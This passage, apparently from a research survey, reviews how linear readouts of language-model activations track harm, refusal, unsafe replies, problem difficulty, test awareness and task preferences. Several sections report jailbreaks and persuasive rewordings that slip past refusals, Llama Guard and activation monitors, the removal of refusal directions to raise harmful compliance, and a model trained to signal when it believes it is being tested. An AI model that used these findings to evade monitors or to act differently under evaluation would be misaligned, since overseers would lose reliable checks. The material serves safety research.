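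The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than make refusal more likely, because the model expressed the new assessment with a word that usually introduces compliance. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret because "No" is a typical refusal word. A direction that promoted such words could keep the answer at "No" even if it also affected the judgment.

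Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) weakened the refusal signal without reversing the harm signal. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely affected the harm signal. Chua and colleagues found that some jailbreaks instead suppress the harm signal in the prompt, but that signs of harm reappear while the model writes its reply. A readout of the prompt would miss these later signs.

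One observation behind the study has not held up well. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacked the template tokens after the request, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models and found that the replies became less coherent rather than more compliant. Without those tokens, the number of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B appeared to accept rose from 39 to 226, but the share of those replies that actually complied fell from 88% to 10%. This result doesn't undermine the comparison of the two positions, which Mishra and colleagues tested separately with the full template.

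### What the decision to refuse depends on

Even if models represent harm separately from refusal, their decision to refuse might still depend on everything they represent about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints. Difference-of-means directions from three datasets of moral and neutral texts, one per dataset, formed a three-dimensional "moral subspace". Reblitz-Richardson then copied progressively larger parts of this subspace between the requests in each of 42 matched pairs and measured the effect on the model's moral judgment and its tendency to refuse.

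Moral judgment changed more as the copied part grew, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction produced. Roughly three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral subspace. Removing the refusal direction reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero but hardly changed the measure of moral judgment (0.73 compared with 0.75). In this model, refusal apparently depends on a narrow signal of harm and only a little on the model's other moral information.

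The two capacities also developed at different stages of training. The moral subspace was almost in its final form by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated it by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor in the pretrained model, with a cosine of 0.155 between that precursor and the final direction.

The causal evidence comes from one model, OLMo-3, and not all the other models follow its pattern. Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B responded to broad moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear at this sample size. GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers, relied on harm, but its written reasoning could change the decision in either direction. Even in OLMo-3, a refusal shows only that some harm signal was present, not that the model's wider moral assessment favoured refusing.

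### A statistic based on models that disagree

Mishra and colleagues treat a harm readout's score as a mixture of a judgment of the request and the model's plan to refuse. A readout could predict refusals without containing the plan, because the features that make a request look harmful also make most models refuse it. For the same reason, a classifier that doesn't use the model's activations can predict refusals.

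Their solution is to compare models on the requests that only one of them refuses. For models A and B, take every request that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the AUROC of A's readout for A's refusals on these requests, and π_BA the AUROC of B's readout for B's refusals. The disagreement statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Suppose both models have the same score for every request, as they would if the score came from the text alone. Exactly one of the two models refused each request here, so their refusals are opposites, like the verdict and the label on disagreement items. The two AUROCs therefore add up to one and Π is zero, however well the score detects harm.

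Here is an invented example with four requests:

| Request | Refused by | Shared score | A's own readout | B's own readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Q | A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| R | B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| S | B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With the shared score, the request that A refused ranks higher in three of the four pairs, all except the pair Q and R. So π_AB is 0.75, π_BA is 0.25 and Π is zero. With separate readouts, each model's own refusals rank higher in three of the four pairs, so both AUROCs are 0.75 and Π is 0.5.

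A readout that followed its model's decision perfectly would score 1, but noise in the refusal labels makes this unrealistic. As a more practical reference, Mishra and colleagues used the probability that the model's first word would be a typical opening for a refusal, which scored 0.45. The statistic also cancels any part of the plan that all the models share, so a value near zero doesn't prove that a readout measures judgment alone.

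### Fifteen models at two positions

The researchers applied the test to 15 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba, Google and AI2. They examined 38 readouts, 19 at each position, including linear probes, small neural networks, refusal directions and versions of *Latent Guard*, the harm detector that Zhao and colleagues built from their findings. Latent Guard compares a new request's activation h with the mean activations of refused harmful requests, μ⁺, and accepted harmless ones, μ⁻. It averages over the layers:

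score = average of [ cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻) ]

It flags the request if the score is at least zero. Mishra and colleagues fitted it to 200 requests per model and tested it on 410 harmful and 638 harmless requests from other sources. These are the medians for the two positions:

| Measure | End of request | Just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the harm label | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| AUROC for the model's refusals | 0.81 | 0.95 |
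| AUROC for refusals, harmful requests only | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| AUROC for refusals, harmless requests only | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Disagreement statistic Π | +0.04 | +0.23 |

At the end of the request, Latent Guard predicted refusals among harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.62 for a text-only classifier trained on the same 200 requests. When the researchers compared only requests that equally many other models refused, Latent Guard's AUROC fell to 0.59 at the end of the request but was 0.76 just before the reply. The readout at the end of the request thus contains little information specific to the model's own decision, while the one before the reply contains a lot. The end-of-request readout depended most on the model's own decision when requests were harmless, where it still partly tracked mistaken refusals in six of the 15 models.

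At the token just before the reply, the model's internal states in the first 40% of layers were about as independent of the decision to refuse as its states at the end of the request. The link to the decision grew stronger in later layers, and in the last layers it was nearly as strong as the link between the first-word probability and the decision.

The models refused between 198 and 340 of the harmful requests and between 23 and 123 of the harmless ones. The label's AUROC for predicting refusals could therefore be at most 0.92, which it would reach for a model that refused 340 harmful requests and 23 harmless ones. The readout just before the reply had a median AUROC of 0.95 and exceeded 0.92 in at least 12 of the 15 models, so it predicted most models' refusals better than the label could. However, the readout was trained on labels that combined harm and behaviour, and it was taken at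 the position where the final layer determines the reply's first word.

### Detecting reworded requests

The activation readouts were almost perfect at both positions on familiar kinds of request, so Mishra and colleagues built a harder test from 2,248 reworded requests. The harmful ones had changes of style, persuasive framing or jailbreak-style wrapping, and the harmless ones had similar wrapping or alarming words. The models refused about a third of the harmful requests and one in twenty of the harmless ones.

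The researchers compared each readout with the model's own refusals by setting the readout's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused. When read at the end of the request, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful requests, while refusal caught 32%. It did worse than refusal in 13 models and better in none. When read just before the reply, it caught 44%, and the median gain within a model was 7 percentage points.

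The gain was associated with the plan to refuse. Four readouts built as refusal directions did about as well at the same position, catching 40% to 45%. Among all 38 readouts, those with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points over refusal, those with a Π of 0.25 or more gained 4 to 10 points, and none had a Π between those values.

A readout of the decision can catch more harmful requests than the decision itself, partly because it gives a graded score and can register a reluctance that doesn't lead to a refusal. The method of labelling replies also contributes. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, then had another language model audit 264 of the replies. Of 135 replies to harmful requests that contained no listed phrase, and so counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals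 worded differently. Qwen3-8B, for example, answered a request for statistics supporting a stereotype by saying that no credible evidence supported it.

The phrase list also counted some answers as refusals. Among requests with a persuasive framing, only 17 of the 39 responses it counted as refusals were real ones, because an apology often came before partial help. Much of the readout's apparent advantage over the model therefore came from the list's errors, but some of it was real. The researchers read the openings of 12 supposed answers that the readout had flagged, and three or four complied outright.

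### How more harm labels change a readout

If the readout before the reply measured the model's judgment of harm, training it on more harm labels should improve it. If it measured the decision, more harm labels should pull it away from its most useful signal. Mishra and colleagues tested this with linear probes at that position:

| Training requests per class | Disagreement statistic Π | Median gain over refusal |
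|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | +8.2 points |
| 500 | 0.18 | +3.2 points |
| 2,000 | 0.12 | −2.5 points |

The training sets help to explain the decline because they include harmful requests that don't sound harmful and harmless ones that do. A model's decision to refuse predicts the label less reliably on such requests, so logistic regression can fit the labels better by giving it less weight. The cosine between the probe's direction and the difference of class means fell from 0.94 with 100 requests per class to 0.21 with 2,000.

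Latent Guard can't adjust its weights in this way, because it always uses the class means. When trained on the same 2,000 requests per class, it was still linked to the decision (a Π of 0.41) and kept its gain of about 7 points. The two readouts used the same harm labels at the same position, but one followed the model's decision much more closely, so the training labels alone don't determine what a readout tracks.

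More training data did help the linear probes at the end of the request. With 2,000 requests per class, they caught 31.5% of the reworded harmful requests, about the same as refusal. A text classifier using sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) did as well with the same training data. The probes had one clear advantage over that classifier, an AUROC 0.11 higher on requests with persuasive framing. They also wrongly flagged far fewer harmless requests with alarming wording. But with the threshold set to take advantage of this, the probe flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrapping, compared with 4% for refusal.

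Zhao and colleagues had reported better results for Latent Guard. On harmful requests with persuasive framing, it was 75% accurate in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 still usually scored such requests above harmless ones, but most of the scores fell below its threshold for flagging a request. Llama Guard 3 had a higher AUROC than Latent Guard in every model. Latent Guard's accuracy on harmful requests also doesn't show how many harmless ones it would flag.

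### Predicting unsafe replies

Li and colleagues at Fujitsu Research fitted one readout to harm labels and another, introduced earlier, to labels for the safety of the model's replies. They labeled a reply unsafe if at least three of four judge models rated it unsafe.

One request asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and Llama-3.1-8B replied, "I can't fulfill that request." The harm readout was 0.998 and the unsafe-reply readout was 0.069. The request was harmful and the reply was safe, so both scores were correct, and neither could be used in place of the other.

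The researchers tested the unsafe-reply readouts on 1,000 prompts per model, half of them harmful. The last column below gives the highest AUROC that the harm label could have reached, which assumes that every unsafe reply followed a harmful request:

| Model | Unsafe replies | Readout, all prompts | Readout, harmful prompts only | Harm label, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 0.983 | 0.973 | 0.76 |
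| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 0.889 | 0.850 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 174 | 0.899 | 0.810 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 0.938 | 0.898 | 0.76 |

For Llama, each unsafe reply forms a pair with each of 951 safe ones. The label ranks the unsafe reply higher in the 500 pairs where the safe reply followed a harmless request, and ties in the other 451. Counting each tie as half gives (500 + 225.5)/951 = 0.76. In all four models, the readout's whole 95% interval lies above the label's maximum.

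This is the clearest case so far of a readout predicting a model's behaviour better than the dataset label does. The result has limited precision, though, because three of the models gave only about 50 unsafe replies each. The target also depends on the judge models, so the readout may have learned some of their errors.

### A good forecast and an independent check

Li and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the prompt, where Mishra and colleagues found that readouts follow the model's decision. Reading there helps predict the reply but is a weakness for checking the model, because a framing that makes the model less likely to refuse also lowers the score of a readout that tracks refusal.

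Mishra and colleagues found many such failures among 750 harmful requests with persuasive framing. Llama-3-8B answered 366 of these requests, Gemma-3-12B answered 411 and Qwen3-8B answered 568 with no flag from Llama Guard 3 or from Latent Guard at either position. The readout before the reply also matched mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Gemma-3-12B refused to list synonyms for "happy" that a student could "murder" in an essay, and the readout flagged the request. Llama-3-8B answered the same request, and its readout before the reply did not flag it.

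Unlike a refusal readout, an unsafe-reply readout has to predict which requests the model will answer harmfully. To do this perfectly, it needs information about harm as well as about the decision, since answering a harmless request is safe. If the activations contained no information about the harm in a disguised request, the readout could not identify the reply as unsafe. Li and colleagues found that their harm readouts transferred to requests from an outside dataset, with AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886, but they did not test the unsafe-reply readouts there, so it is unknown whether the 0.983 would hold for rewordings like those of Mishra and colleagues.

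An unsafe-reply readout could still give early warning. In a timing test by Li and colleagues, processing the prompt alone took about 1.2% of the time needed to generate and judge a reply. But an independent check must be able to detect harm when the model doesn't act on it. In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 caught 39.5% of the reworded harmful requests at the same false-alarm rate as refusal. The best activation readouts caught more, but Llama Guard 3's score doesn't depend on the model under test, so that model's decision can't affect it.

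### Refusals decided during reasoning

Chat models that answer immediately have to decide whether to refuse by the end of the prompt, but models that reason first can decide later, which limits what a readout of the prompt can predict. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, using four open reasoning models and 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. They generated five chains of reasoning per prompt and sampled five final replies per chain. An automatic grader scored how far each reply complied, from 0 to 1.

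The scores varied much less once the researchers fixed the chain of reasoning, which suggests that the prompt alone did not always settle the decision. In GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation of the scores for a fixed chain averaged only 0.003. Some prompts led to refusal every time. In those cases, the model may have decided before reasoning, or it may have decided while reasoning and always reached the same conclusion.

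On some prompts, the opening sentence of the reasoning was enough to determine whether the model complied. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B different opening sentences for the same request for help with a crime. When the opening presented the question as something the model was trying to figure out, the average compliance score over 15 runs was 0.98. When it described someone asking the model for this help, the score was 0.00. A second model trained on the outputs of the same larger model showed similar patterns. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually.

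Yamaguchi and colleagues also built refusal directions from self-labels, using prompts that a model consistently refused or consistently answered. They averaged activations over either the end of the prompt or the whole chain of reasoning. Removing these directions increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in models that answer immediately. It also typically reduced scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

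If a model refuses a request after some chains of reasoning but not others, a readout taken at the prompt can at best estimate how often it will refuse. A later readout could use what the model has written so far, but would leave less time to intervene. Mishra and colleagues switched off reasoning in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, so their results for those two models do not cover decisions made after reasoning.

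## Difficulty and test awareness: human labels against the model's own record

A competition mathematics problem can have two difficulty scores, one from the students who sat the contest and one from a model's attempts at it, so human labels can be compared directly with the model's own record. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained readouts on both scores, using the same models and problems.

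### Two scores for the same problem

The problems and their human scores come from *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), which starts from the percentage of contestants who solved each problem. That percentage depends on who entered, so a problem set for strong students can look easier than it is. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, addresses this by placing problems and students on one scale. In its simplest version, the chance that student j solves problem i is

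P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − bᵢ))

where θⱼ is the student's ability and bᵢ is the problem's difficulty. A student whose ability equals the difficulty solves the problem half the time, and one whose ability is a point higher solves it 73% of the time. Lugoloobi and colleagues used difficulty scores that run from 0 for the easiest problem to 1 for the hardest.

The model's score is its success rate, the share of its attempts that reach the right answer. The researchers sampled 50 attempts per problem from two Qwen2.5-Math models and five from GPT-OSS-20B, which they ran at three reasoning settings. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and tested the readouts on 2,975 problems. These are the rank correlations between each prediction and its target:

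| Target and input | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, activations | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, text only | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Own success, activations | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Own success, text only | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Human difficulty was easier to predict from activations than the model's own success in every case, but much of that difficulty is visible in the wording of the problem. Activations improved on the text-only baseline by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's own success.

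### Why the harder target predicts failure better

Lugoloobi and colleagues then tested what best predicted whether GPT-OSS-20B's most common answer out of five would be wrong. At all three reasoning settings, the readout trained on the model's own results predicted failure better than the human difficulty scores did. Because the comparison used the human scores themselves, even a perfect readout of them would have done worse than the readout trained on the model's results.

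The two results are compatible because a readout can predict its target accurately even when the target is only weakly related to the model's failures. In *RIDE* (2025), human ratings of how hard the mathematics problems were had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with the error rates of a pool of language models. Even a readout that reproduced those ratings exactly would have the same 0.34 correlation with the error rates. A mediocre readout of the models' own success could easily do better.

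Human difficulty is probably easier to read because it averages over many students and depends heavily on topic and wording. A success rate also contains sampling noise. If a model succeeds with probability p on each of K attempts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/K). When p is 0.5, the standard error is 0.22 for five attempts and 0.07 for 50. The Qwen models had 50 attempts per problem and their readouts reached only 0.64, so noise can't explain the whole difference.

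### Longer reasoning

The two kinds of difficulty moved further apart as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer:

| Reasoning setting | Accuracy on the problems | AUROC for success, own-record readout |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60.3% | 0.793 |
| Medium | 77.8% | 0.735 |
| High | 83.7% | 0.691 |

Over the same range, the rank correlation between this readout's predicted difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. With more reasoning, the model solves many problems that students find hard, so human difficulty becomes a worse predictor of where the model will fail. The model still writes more on those problems, even when it is likely to solve them, so the length of its reasoning correlates more closely with human difficulty than with its chance of failure.

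The readout of the model's own success also gets worse, for at least two likely reasons. Success increasingly depends on reasoning the model has not yet done when the researchers read its activations, as with the refusals that models decide on while reasoning. And when a model solves most problems on all five attempts, those problems have the same success rate and can't be ranked against each other.

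Lugoloobi and colleagues also report a drop from 0.78 to 0.64 in the average AUROC over three other mathematics benchmarks, but that figure overstates the trend. Most of the drop comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a contest for strong high-school students. At the highest setting the model failed only two of these, so the AUROC is computed from just 56 pairs of a failed and a solved problem. On the 5,000 test problems of MATH, the AUROC barely changed (0.848 at the lowest setting and 0.855 at the highest).

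An earlier study, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), examined 60 models and found correlations of up to 0.88 for human difficulty scores and 0.58 for scores derived from language models. But it could not separate the type of label from the choice of problems, because the human scores were for contest problems and the model-derived scores were for GSM8K's school maths. The model-derived scores also came from other models on a public leaderboard, which *Easy2Hard-Bench* had selected so that the resulting ranking would match human checks.

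Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked a 1.5B model through reinforcement learning on mathematics. The readout of human-labelled difficulty improved during training, while the readout of model-derived difficulty got worse, and they concluded that human annotations are the more stable signal. But the model-derived labels described other models' failures, so the result doesn't show that this model lost information about its own failures.

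### Success is not a verdict

A model's verdict on a problem's difficulty would be a rating, which is distinct from both human difficulty labels and the model's success on the problem. Success measures performance, and researchers need an answer key to determine it. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compares models' ratings with human difficulty and with the models' own results. The ratings agreed more with other models' ratings than with human difficulty, and the models' results agreed with human difficulty even less than their ratings did. The ratings predicted the models' own errors at close to chance. A readout of success may therefore be a poor guide to what a model would say about difficulty.

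A model's verdict can also be easier to predict than its success. Ashok and May could often predict which option Llama-3.1-8B would choose after it wrote an explanation, but they failed to predict whether that option would be wrong. They attribute this failure to the model lacking the necessary knowledge. The choice depends only on the model and the prompt, but its correctness also depends on facts that the model may not have.

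Even so, the difficulty results are relevant to verdicts. The same activations could be used to predict two related quantities, and the training labels determined which one a readout tracked. Readouts trained on human labels matched their own target more closely than readouts trained on the model's own record matched theirs, but they were worse at predicting what the model did. A high score against human labels is therefore weak evidence that a readout describes the model.

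### Recognising a test

Whether a model thinks it is being tested is closer to a verdict, but researchers have no direct record of it when the model doesn't mention it. Donnelly and colleagues created one by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answers when it believed it was being tested. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that do this. Further training removed most remarks about testing from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers.

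The sign often disagreed with the label that a prompt would get from its source. These are the shares of answers that contained it when the system prompt told the model it belonged to the fictional family, and when the prompt added that this was an evaluation:

| Prompts | Source label | Sign present | Sign present when told of an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | Test | 99.7% | 99.9% |
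| HarmBench (harmful requests) | Test | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks with tools) | Test | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | Ordinary use | 14.8% | 62.1% |

The sign appeared in less than 1% of answers in the 14 datasets where the researchers instead told the model it was not being evaluated. The sign therefore responds to the idea of evaluation, though not to every reason for suspecting one. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that the question looked like a test (rank correlation 0.42), but not where it had suspected the user's motives (−0.09).

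Donnelly and colleagues tested ten linear readouts built from the original model, which had never learned about the sign. Four were directions between contrasting prompts, such as one that tells the model it is talking to a real user and another that says it is talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers supplied the labels for these. The other six used self-labels, taken from remarks about testing that another language model identified in the original model's reasoning.

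At the most informative position, just before the reasoning began, the best self-labelled readout had a median AUC (another name for AUROC) of 0.661 across four datasets. The medians for the contrasting prompts ranged from 0.45 to 0.56. The table compares the best self-labelled readout with one of the contrasting-prompt directions, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Dataset | Contrasting prompts | Remarks in the model's reasoning |
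|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 (0.442–0.512) | 0.794 (0.763–0.826) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.931 (0.920–0.942) | 0.850 (0.833–0.866) |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 (0.452–0.535) | 0.512 (0.470–0.553) |
| Triggers | 0.443 (0.385–0.502) | 0.527 (0.465–0.590) |

All the prompts in a dataset have the same source label, so that label would score 0.5, the chance level, in every row. For the self-labelled readout, the intervals on EvalAwareBench and Triggers include 0.5. The high scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, are weak evidence of recognition, because whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. WildChat is therefore the only dataset on which self-labels clearly succeeded.

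Self-labels did not guarantee a better readout either. The weakest of the six had a median of 0.477, while the Jacobian Lens, which needed no labelled examples, reached 0.717 in the best of 22 versions. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation makes more likely. Researchers supplied lists of words about evaluation and deployment and compared the two.

The contrasting-prompt direction in the table poorly predicted which prompts would normally produce the sign, but it was the most effective direction for steering. Adding it to the activations raised the share of HarmBench answers with the sign from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.2%.

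The experiment has one fine-tuned model, and the readouts come from the version before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have changed the activations enough to lower the scores, so the failures don't show that the information was absent.

### Predicting success before the answer

A readout of a model's own success could be using information about how hard the question is for language models in general, whether this particular model knows the answer, or both. General difficulty could also be estimated from another model's activations or from the text alone.

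Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, compared activations with question text as predictors of whether a model would answer correctly. They recorded activations at the end of trivia questions in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they used the difference between the mean activations for correctly and incorrectly answered questions as a direction for predicting success. A classifier that used a separate embedding of the question's text did slightly better on new trivia questions. But on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, the direction beat the best baseline by 0.04 to 0.22 AUROC. Its score also correlated strongly with the models' "I don't know" replies. No method predicted success on GSM8K well, so the direction did not carry over from trivia to mathematical reasoning.

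Comparing answers to the same question removes difficulty as an explanation. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with a 2.6B model that runs each token through its layers four times. The readout used the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic questions, from responses that had not yet stated an answer. It predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probability. On 1,164 further questions, however, token probability combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the readout.

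Kirin then compared pairs of responses to the same question, one that would end correctly and one that would not. The readout scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it was detecting more than difficulty. But a separate language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well on the second set of questions, which suggests that much of the signal was visible in the text.

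Once a model has answered, its activations may add little to what an observer can see. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) adds hidden states to a predictor that already uses information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. In a task about whether an identifier existed in a knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. That task left little room for improvement, because the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen.

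### Another model's activations

Ashuach and colleagues asked most directly whether a model has privileged knowledge, meaning that its own state contains information about its correctness that another model's state lacks. They trained readouts to predict whether one model would answer correctly, using either that model's activations or those of another model reading the same question. The main experiment covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They also took activations from a separate embedding model.

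On the full test sets, only Gemma was predicted better from its own activations than from other models' activations, by about 0.02 AUROC on factual questions. Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they may simply have represented the questions better.

The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a readout from another model could do well by predicting that model's own success. Ashuach and colleagues removed this shortcut by testing only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its success better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. The study describes the gain as about 5%, which is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, not a gain of 0.05 AUROC. In mathematics,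 a model's own activations had no consistent advantage.

The test questions also put the outside readout at a disadvantage. On these questions, the outside model is right exactly when the target model is wrong, so any information the outside model's activations carry about its own success lowers the readout's score, as with the disagreement statistic for refusals. The measured gain may therefore combine what the target's activations show about the target with what the outside model's activations show about the outside model. The gain would still be evidence that models carry information about their own success, but it could overstate the benefit of using a model's own activations.

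On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in early layers, became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15 and generally grew with depth. This pattern supports an explanation based on memory, in which the model gradually retrieves, or fails to retrieve, a particular fact. The difficulty of a math problem may depend more on its structure, which any competent model can represent. When the researchers added Qwen3-32B, all four models still had a significant advantage on two of the factual datasets, but the result on the third was weaker.

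Other studies find no privileged knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains a language model on the records of many models. The trained model predicted other models' correctness as well as its own, and did better than models trained to predict only their own correctness. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. After training on the other's record, each model predicted it as well as the other model did when trained on the same record.

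*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compares a model's yes-or-no confidence in its answer with the average confidence of 20 models. The average predicted the model's correctness better in all but one case, where the two were nearly equal. An average of 20 judgments is less noisy than a single one, so this result alone doesn't show that the model lacks private information.

These three studies test what models report or can learn to predict in their output, whereas Ashuach and colleagues trained classifiers on activations. A model could contain a small private signal that it does not use when assessing itself. Shared successes could also hide such a signal, as they did in the full test sets. The evidence supports at most a small advantage for a model's own activations in predicting correctness, and only on factual questions.

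### Choosing a prompt format

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) also compares human labels with self-labels, using them to train classifiers that choose between two formats for each multiple-choice question. In one format, the model picks a letter from a list of options. In the other, the researcher scores the text of each option by the probability the model assigns to it as a continuation.

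For the human labels, the researchers annotated 200 questions per benchmark using rules about sentence structure. They assigned the continuation format only when an option would complete the question as a natural sentence. For the self-labels, they tried both formats on the model. If only one format gave the right answer, and gave that answer a higher probability, it became the label. If both were right, the label was the format with the clearly larger margin between its top two options. They discarded questions that the model got wrong in both formats.

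The table shows the average change in accuracy over 22 models, in percentage points, compared with using each model's better format for the whole benchmark:

| Benchmark | Human labels | Self-labels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −16.96 | +0.67 |
| MMLU | −7.89 | −1.21 |
| PIQA | −6.19 | +7.40 |
| WinoGrande | −1.18 | +6.97 |
| HellaSwag | −0.28 | +5.66 |

This classifier takes the question's text as input, so the study compares labels but does not test activations. Its target is again accuracy rather than a verdict, and making the self-labels requires an answer key. The self-labels could also cover far more questions than the 200 that people annotated for each benchmark.

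A more serious problem is that the classifier's input includes the index of the correct answer. Suppose a model always chooses A when given lettered options, and is right 55% of the time in the continuation format. On two-option questions, a classifier could raise accuracy to about 77.5% by choosing the lettered format whenever the correct answer was A and the continuation format otherwise, without the model knowing anything more. A classifier could learn this trick from self-labels, but not from the annotators' rules about sentence structure. The smallest Qwen3 model went from about 53% to 81% on WinoGrande, which has two options per question, so the trick may account for some of the gain.

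Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier on the majority label from three models. It did nearly as well as classifiers trained on self-labels on most benchmarks, which they take as evidence that format preferences are largely shared. But in the six models they report in detail, self-labels were 2 to 11 points better on WinoGrande. That could reflect real differences between the models' preferences, or each model's bias toward a particular letter.

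## Preferences and quality ratings: the model's choice and the human's

If a language model would rather write a short story than solve an equation, there is no correct answer to compare that choice with. The model's choices are the only record of its preferences, so researchers have to train a readout of those preferences on self-labels. When a model judges which of two answers is better, people have usually compared the same answers, so researchers can train on either the model's judgments or the human ones.

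### From choices to utilities

Suppose a model chooses repeatedly among three tasks, and a researcher fits utilities to its choices with the formula from *Utility Engineering* given earlier. If every variance is 0.5, the formula reduces to P(i over j) = Φ(μᵢ − μⱼ), so each choice rate implies a gap between two utilities:

| Choice | How often | Implied gap in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Story over equation | 69% | 0.5 |
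| Equation over phishing email | 84% | 1.0 |
| Story over phishing email | 93% | 1.5 |

Only the gaps between utilities matter, so the phishing email's utility can be set to 0. The equation's utility is then 1.0 and the story's is 1.5, which reproduces all three rates. If the model had chosen the story over the email only 80% of the time, the gap between them would be 0.84. No three utilities could then match every rate at these variances, so the fit would be a compromise. The fit is worst when preferences form a cycle, with the model preferring the story to the equation, the equation to the email, and the email to the story. In tests of 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, *Utility Engineering* found such cycles in under 1% of sampled triples for the largest models.

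A readout can then learn to predict the utilities from activations. Ridge regression, the usual method for a numerical target, finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σ (μᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where μᵢ is the fitted utility of task i, hᵢ is its activation, and the last term is the same penalty as in logistic regression.

### Predicting choices between tasks

Gilg and colleagues did this for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They drew 6,000 tasks from five sources, including real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the readout, 1,000 to choose the penalty and 1,000 to test the result. For each choice, the model was given two tasks and picked one to complete, but the readout used only the activation at the end of a prompt containing a single task.

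On new tasks, its predictions had a Pearson correlation with the fitted utilities of 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training and tested on it, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872.

A readout might achieve this by detecting only what a task is about, not how the model values it. As a text-only baseline, Gilg and colleagues trained a linear readout to predict the same utilities from a separate text encoder. The readouts from the two language models' activations did better, especially on unseen topics.

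A stronger test is to keep the task fixed and change the model's preference. After an instruction such as "you adore cheese", changes in the readout's scores for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. A classifier might produce the same correlation by detecting the repeated word, so the researchers also gave the models conflicting tastes, such as loving cheese but finding mathematics tedious, and offered them mathematics problems about cheese. The correlation was still 0.88, even though the instruction didn't specify how to weigh the two tastes.

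The readout also gave true statements higher scores than false ones, although its training labels had nothing to do with truth. The averages were 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. Beyond preferences between tasks, the readout may register a general distinction between what the model treats favourably and unfavourably.

### Preferences under a persona

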